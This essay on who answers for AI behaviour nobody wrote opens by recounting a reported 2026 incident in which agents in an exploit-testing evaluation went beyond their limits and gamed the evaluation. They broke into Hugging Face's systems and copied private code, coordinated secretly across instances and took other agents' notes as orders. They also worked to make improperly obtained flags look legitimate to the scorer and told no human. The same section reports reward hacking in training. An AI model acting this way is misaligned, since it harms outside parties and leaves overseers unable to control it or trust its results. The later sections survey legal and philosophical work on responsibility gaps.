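In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps) a known weakness in a program. The agent has to turn that weakness into a working attack and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents were clearly instructed to use only the weakness they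 were given, and warned that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had set up the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the agents got into parts of its systems and copied private code. Most of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

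The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages were unsolved.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive for each. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. METR did not check these classifications closely, and the classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. The two accounts are similar, since stolen answers and knowledge of the scoring can both let an agent pass a test without doing it.

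According to Greenblatt's summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had worked out within about four hours how to produce the flag for any task. OpenAI had no check on how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to look through their records for signs of cheating. They spent the next few days trying to make an improperly obtained flag look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

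So the rule about using only the given weakness did affect the agents' behaviour, because they treated it as information about what the scorer would check. If OpenAI had left out the rule and the agents had expected no check, many of them would probably have handed in their flags and stopped. This is a guess, since nobody has reported running that comparison. If it is right, the attack depended on an instruction that the agents were breaking, much as the hotel's replies mentioned the building work because Elena had told the model not to mention it.

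METR's evidence makes it hard to believe the suggestion in Fortune (2026), published shortly after the attack became public, that the models might not have thought of what they were doing as cheating. In the records METR later examined for this, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. One agent refused to take part and called the attack malicious. Another acknowledged that it was out of scope but decided to go on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Very few agents considered telling a human, and none did.

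A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the case, proposed the simpler explanation that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer all help it do so. This explains a good deal, but it doesn't so easily explain why some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances and could benefit only the others. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own attempts, so they had little to lose, but they could also have done nothing.

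OpenAI thinks the cooperation came from training in which models worked together through an official tool. METR adds that agents may have taken one another's messages as instructions. Of the 100 agents it classified, 25 joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work. These 25 arguably did as they were told, but no person told them, and the Model Spec's ranking gives no authority to a note that a model comes across in shared storage.

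OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Cheating of this kind and breaking into systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the experimental model. This fits the view of reward as a filter, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own review. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

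After the incident, OpenAI ran something close to a removal test. It measured how often a model broke into systems outside its task, first with the short, general prompts it uses in research, then with the prompt and surrounding software it uses in its products. With the product setup, whose prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate with the research prompts.

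This is the sceptics' best evidence, because it suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the test conditions. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the prompt and the software together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the prompt. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some cases when there are many agents. If 5% of runs went wrong before, 0.05% would afterwards, or 5 in every 10,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands.

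The agents did sometimes obey a prohibition. One found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to his data. It questioned whether this would be improper and asked the other agents for consent. One refused, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent did not send the email.

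## Who answers for behaviour that nobody wrote

When software does harm, people often argue about whether anyone told it to, because they want to know whom to blame. Suppose an ambulance dispatch program sends a crew to the wrong end of town, and a patient dies. The family's lawyer may say that a computer only does what it is told, so the program's makers are responsible. The company's lawyer may reply that the program learned its routes from past journeys and nobody told it to send the crew there, so nobody is responsible.

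The company's inference works only if nobody can be responsible for what a machine does unless they told it to do it. The family's inference strictly requires a different premise, that telling a machine to do something is enough to make a person responsible. But their lawyer would have little reason to insist that somebody told the program where to go unless she thought the makers would otherwise escape responsibility. Anyone who blames the programmer by citing Samuel's view that a machine's intentions are really its programmer's is arguing in the same way.

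Telling a program to do something isn't enough to make the programmer responsible for it. If a payroll programmer copies a misprinted tax rate from the tax office's own website, he has explicitly told his program to deduct the wrong amount, but most people would blame the tax office.

### Dogs, bus drivers and power tools

A person can also be responsible without giving an instruction. Under California's Civil Code, a dog's owner must compensate anyone the dog bites in a public place, even if the dog had never bitten before and the owner had no reason to think it would. The owner is liable even if he didn't tell the dog to bite and was shouting at it to stop.

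Employers can be liable for acts they have forbidden. In an English case of 1862, *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and caused an accident. The company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because the driver had been doing his job, however badly. OpenAI's agents were also under instructions that ruled out the attack on Hugging Face, but those instructions don't settle whether OpenAI has to answer for it.

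Makers of faulty goods can be liable for injuries without having instructed anybody. In *Greenman v Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit the man using it on the forehead. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the injured person can't prove carelessness.

These cases are about who pays, which is a separate question from who deserves blame. If an owner trains his dog well and keeps the gate locked, but the dog gets out in a freak escape and bites the postman, the owner may owe the postman money even though he has done nothing wrong. An owner who leaves the gate open, knowing that his dog attacks strangers, deserves blame even though he never told the dog to bite, because he could see what might happen and didn't take care.

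### Matthias's argument for a gap

The best-known argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, relied on control, which is a better basis than instruction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to act differently.
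2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker controls the design, and the operating manual passes control over its use to the operator.
3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control each thing it does.
4. So it is unjust to hold either of them responsible for those things.
5. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

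If all this is right, there will be more and more harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with the example of a candle. Someone who burns his house down while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect a candle to explode.

His main example of the third step was a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift had been adjusting its own parameters since the manufacturer installed it. It learns by trial and error, so it can't improve without making some mistakes. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it can't use that proof to predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

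Matthias thought that programmers had gradually been losing control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can find and correct any error. In an expert system, the programmer no longer determines the order of the steps but can still read the stored rules. Someone who trains a neural network can't read what it has learned, and someone who evolves programs doesn't write them at all. He described this as a change from coder to "creator of software organisms".

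Matthias exaggerated how much control the coder had, since even a handwritten chess program can bring its queen out early without its designer expecting it. If responsibility required control over every detail, programmers wouldn't be responsible for handwritten programs either. Matthias could answer that the chess programmer could at least inspect the code and find the cause. But then responsibility depends on what somebody could have found out with reasonable effort, and people can find out a good deal about a network by testing it.

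Another of his examples counts against his fourth step. He described a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would sometimes report cancer in a healthy patient. Matthias concluded that blaming the programmer for a false alarm would be unjust, as long as people know the program's limitations. That seems right, but if so, it is because the designers chose well, not because they lacked control. They chose to have more false alarms and fewer missed cancers, and they can be asked to defend that choice.

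He also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, which hides the possibility that the lift's manufacturer should pay the executive without deserving blame. In a footnote, he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. That is a large concession, because the manufacturer does control whether it sells a product.

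The most obvious reply to Matthias develops this point. As Vallor and Vierkant (2024) summarise it in *Find the Gap*, whoever puts a "predictably unpredictable" machine to work is responsible for the harm, because they could have chosen not to. The usual answer is that refusing to use such machines may be worse. Suppose self-driving ambulances would kill ten people a year in a city where human drivers kill fifty. A city that buys them after careful tests has arguably done the right thing, but there will still be ten deaths a year that nobody intended or could individually have prevented. If responsibility gaps exist at all, they exist in cases like this.

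### What a developer can foresee

In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) argue that the dispute depends on whether developers can tell foreseeable outputs from unforeseeable ones. They imagine a spam filter that catches an email with a child's positive HIV test. The parents never see the result, so the child goes untreated and dies. They conclude that developers must be responsible for everything a neural network does or for nothing, because they can't separate the outputs they should have foreseen from those they couldn't have. Chance affects what the network learns, and the emails it later receives keep changing.

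They then deny that this creates a responsibility gap unique to machines. People also develop from partly random beginnings, learn from unpredictable experience and can't always foresee what they will do. If the dilemma is real, it already applied to people, and the problem is with the ordinary notion of responsibility.

The dilemma seems avoidable, because it depends on a demanding definition of foreseeability. Søgaard and Stamatiou count an event as foreseeable if most people would think it highly probable. But a driver who overtakes on a blind bend can foresee a crash, even though one is unlikely. Likewise, if tests show that a filter blocks one genuine email in 10,000, and it handles 50 million genuine emails a day, it will block about 5,000 of them daily. Nobody can predict which ones, but the developer can foresee that some will matter a great deal, and can let users see what the filter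 has blocked.

Courts often draw this distinction between a particular harm and a kind of harm. Søgaard and Stamatiou discuss *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package of fireworks from his arms. The fireworks exploded, and some scales at a distance fell on a woman. The majority decided that the railway was not liable to her. Søgaard and Stamatiou state the principle that most courts follow, which is that a careless person is not liable for a type of harm that his carelessness could not foreseeably cause. They think developers can't apply this principle to neural networks. But a wrongly blocked email is the type of harm that a carelessly built spam filter causes. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, whose developers may not have thought of every type of harm it could do. Each incident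 that becomes public, though, makes the next one of its type easier to foresee.

So the lawyer for the ambulance patient's family doesn't have to prove that anyone instructed the program to send the ambulance to the wrong street. She could ask how often the program made such errors in testing, who decided that error rate was acceptable, and whether a dispatcher could have corrected the mistake in time.

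### Those who deny the gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that learning machines create a responsibility gap. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, presents the core of Tigard's argument as a dilemma. If somebody can trace responsibility for the harm to a person, there is no gap. If nobody can, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, so there is still no gap.

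People already accept that nobody is responsible for some harms. If lightning burns down a family's house, the family has suffered a loss, but it would be confused to look for a culprit. A machine differs from lightning because people built it and profit from it, which is a reason to look hard for someone responsible before concluding that nobody is.

Tigard adds that people have ways of dealing with harm from creatures that can't answer for themselves, such as dogs that bite. When a machine does harm, they can likewise turn to the people behind it or concentrate on making it do better. He also points out that adults often can't give good reasons for what they did, for instance because of unconscious biases, but others still demand answers from them. Vallor and Vierkant agree that gaps in knowledge and control are ordinary in human life, but they think he is too optimistic about machines.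 Blaming a person can improve him because he cares what others think and has something to lose. Neither is true of software, and the many people behind it may be too far removed from the victims for blame to reach them. This worry would remain even if everyone agreed that the machine had been told what to do.

People often list Peter Königs among those who deny the gap, though his main claim is that any gaps that do occur need not trouble us much. According to Søgaard and Stamatiou, he proposes that a responsibility gap can arise only if the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. This rules out many supposed examples. If a company releases a dispatch program without testing it at night, and it fails at night, the company was careless and there is no gap. In the remaining cases, everybody took proper care. When a bridge collapses in a freak storm despite such care, people usually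 compensate the victims and don't think that morality has broken down.

This is persuasive as long as somebody does compensate them. Danaher reports that a European Commission study of self-driving vehicles distinguished several gaps, including one where nobody deserves blame, one where nobody explains the harm to the public and one where nobody pays. Insurance can close the last gap but leaves the others open. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a self-driving vehicle that drives through a camp of homeless people to avoid a traffic jam, and doubt that a corporate fine would satisfy anyone's sense of justice.

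### Filling the gap or leaving it open

Some philosophers accept that there are responsibility gaps and look for someone to fill them. Sven Nyholm compares people who supervise machines to those who supervise other people, who can be responsible for work they didn't do themselves. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Maximilian Kiener considers whether someone could take on responsibility for an AI system's harm simply by saying so, much as a head of department might say "this is on me" after a junior colleague's blameless error. Taking responsibility this way gives the victims somebody to talk to, but it can put the burden on the wrong person. Danaher mentions Madeleine Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated car gets the blame for a system that others designed and control.

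Danaher himself argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His examples are tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong one of them whatever she decides. She can persuade herself that the choice is easy, accept the guilt of making it, or pass both the choice and the guilt to someone else. If she passes the choice to a machine, nobody has to feel guilty, as long as people don't later trace the decision back to her.

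Danaher limits this proposal to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and admits that too much delegation could weaken people's own judgement. Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't remove responsibility. In his view, hospital managers who let a program divide the budget between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the delegated decision leaves someone wronged, as when two sides hand a dispute to an arbitrator. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for a tragic choice.

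Danaher's reply shows that choosing an arbitrator differs from choosing the outcome, but it is less convincing as a reason to want a responsibility gap. The managers still chose the program and its aims, and patients who lose out can reasonably ask for an explanation. If the doctor deserves no blame because she had no good option, she deserves none whether or not a machine decides, and it would be simpler to stop blaming her than to hand the decision to a machine.

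### Where European law draws the line

Whether the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers a system depends partly on who wrote the system's rules. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically. The Act therefore covers a trained network but not the payroll program.

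The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 draw a line between AI and other software that resembles, but doesn't quite match, the distinction between behaviour that people wrote and behaviour that they didn't. The guidelines exclude chess programs that search ahead and score positions by a handwritten formula, though such a program could bring its queen out early without anyone having told it to. They also treat some older expert systems as AI, because these systems draw conclusions from knowledge that human experts encoded. Samuel's checkers program would probably fall outside the definition of AI if the coefficients in its scoring formula were fixed, but inside it once the program adjusted them.

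The definition determines which systems the Act's duties cover, but not who pays when one of them hurts somebody. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. The Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

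That comes close to answering Matthias, one of whose examples was a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and knocks over a child. Under the directive, the manufacturer could not escape liability merely because the robot had taught itself to gallop. The executive in the lift would get no compensation under the directive, which covers injury and property damage but not a missed business deal.

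### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with the company lawyer's inference more directly. In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Under the statute, the fact that nobody told a system to do something is no longer a defence by itself. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, so developers are not liable for everything their systems do. The legislature has left courts to weigh Matthias's argument from missing foresight case by case. This seems sensible, since an unforeseeable harm may excuse a defendant whether a person wrote the behaviour or a machine learned it.

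### A trading program and its programmer's mind

Judges in Singapore have relied on a claim very like the old one. B2C2, a company that quoted prices for cryptocurrencies, used a program to trade on an exchange run by Quoine. In April 2017 a fault left the exchange without normal market prices. SCL's report on the case, *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* (2019), describes seven automatic trades in which B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin. The price was about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

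Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract may fail if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew of the mistake. But two programs had made these contracts, and no person knew about them at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) reasoned that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and will generally "only do what the programmer has programmed it to do". The judges therefore asked whether the programmer, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept such an offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of this.

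B2C2's programmer had set an extreme price for the program to use when it lacked enough market data. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit anyone's mistake, so the contracts stood. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have realised on seeing the trades.

The judges did not infer that the programmer had foreseen the trades just because the program followed his instructions. Critics had objected that he could not have known about a future mistake. The judges answered that programmers need not predict the particular mistake, because the law is concerned with the type of mistake, much as negligence law is concerned with the type of harm. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the trial judge had considered only what the programmer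 knew when he wrote the software. The appeal judges extended the period to when the program made the contract, so the rule could also apply to someone who discovered the problem later and let the program run.

The decision did not settle the question for learning systems. The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) had expected the law on a computer's knowledge to develop, particularly for AI that might have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up the question for non-deterministic systems. But determinism is the wrong criterion for dividing the cases, because a trained network can be deterministic, as the AND unit was, and still behave in ways that no programmer wrote. The Singapore judges had no need to separate determinism from doing only what a programmer wrote,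 because the two go together in a handwritten program.

Suppose a firm trains a trading system by rewarding profit, and the system learns to offer absurd prices whenever a competitor's data feed fails. The programmer never thought of this. If the law considered only what he knew when he wrote the training code, the firm could keep money it made entirely from other people's errors. The appeal judges' wider test could cover the firm if its staff noticed where the profits came from and left the system running. The judges also said that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing, which could cover a firm that avoided looking. The hard case is a firm that checks its system properly and still doesn't notice where the profits come from.

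### Whether the law needs an answer

If a judge decided that training a machine counts as telling it what to do, nothing would change under AB 316 or the rules on faulty products, since neither requires anyone to have given an instruction. A trained network would still be an AI system under the AI Act, even if the judge said that people had defined all of its rules, because recital 12 lists machine learning among the techniques that make something an AI system. The legislators settled that classification without deciding whether training counts as instruction.

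In the Singapore decision, the claim that a program does what its programmer wrote serves as a guide to where the relevant knowledge is. That guide is reliable for a program written line by line, but for a learned system, a court would have to look at the test results, the records of what the system did, and how the people running it interpreted them.
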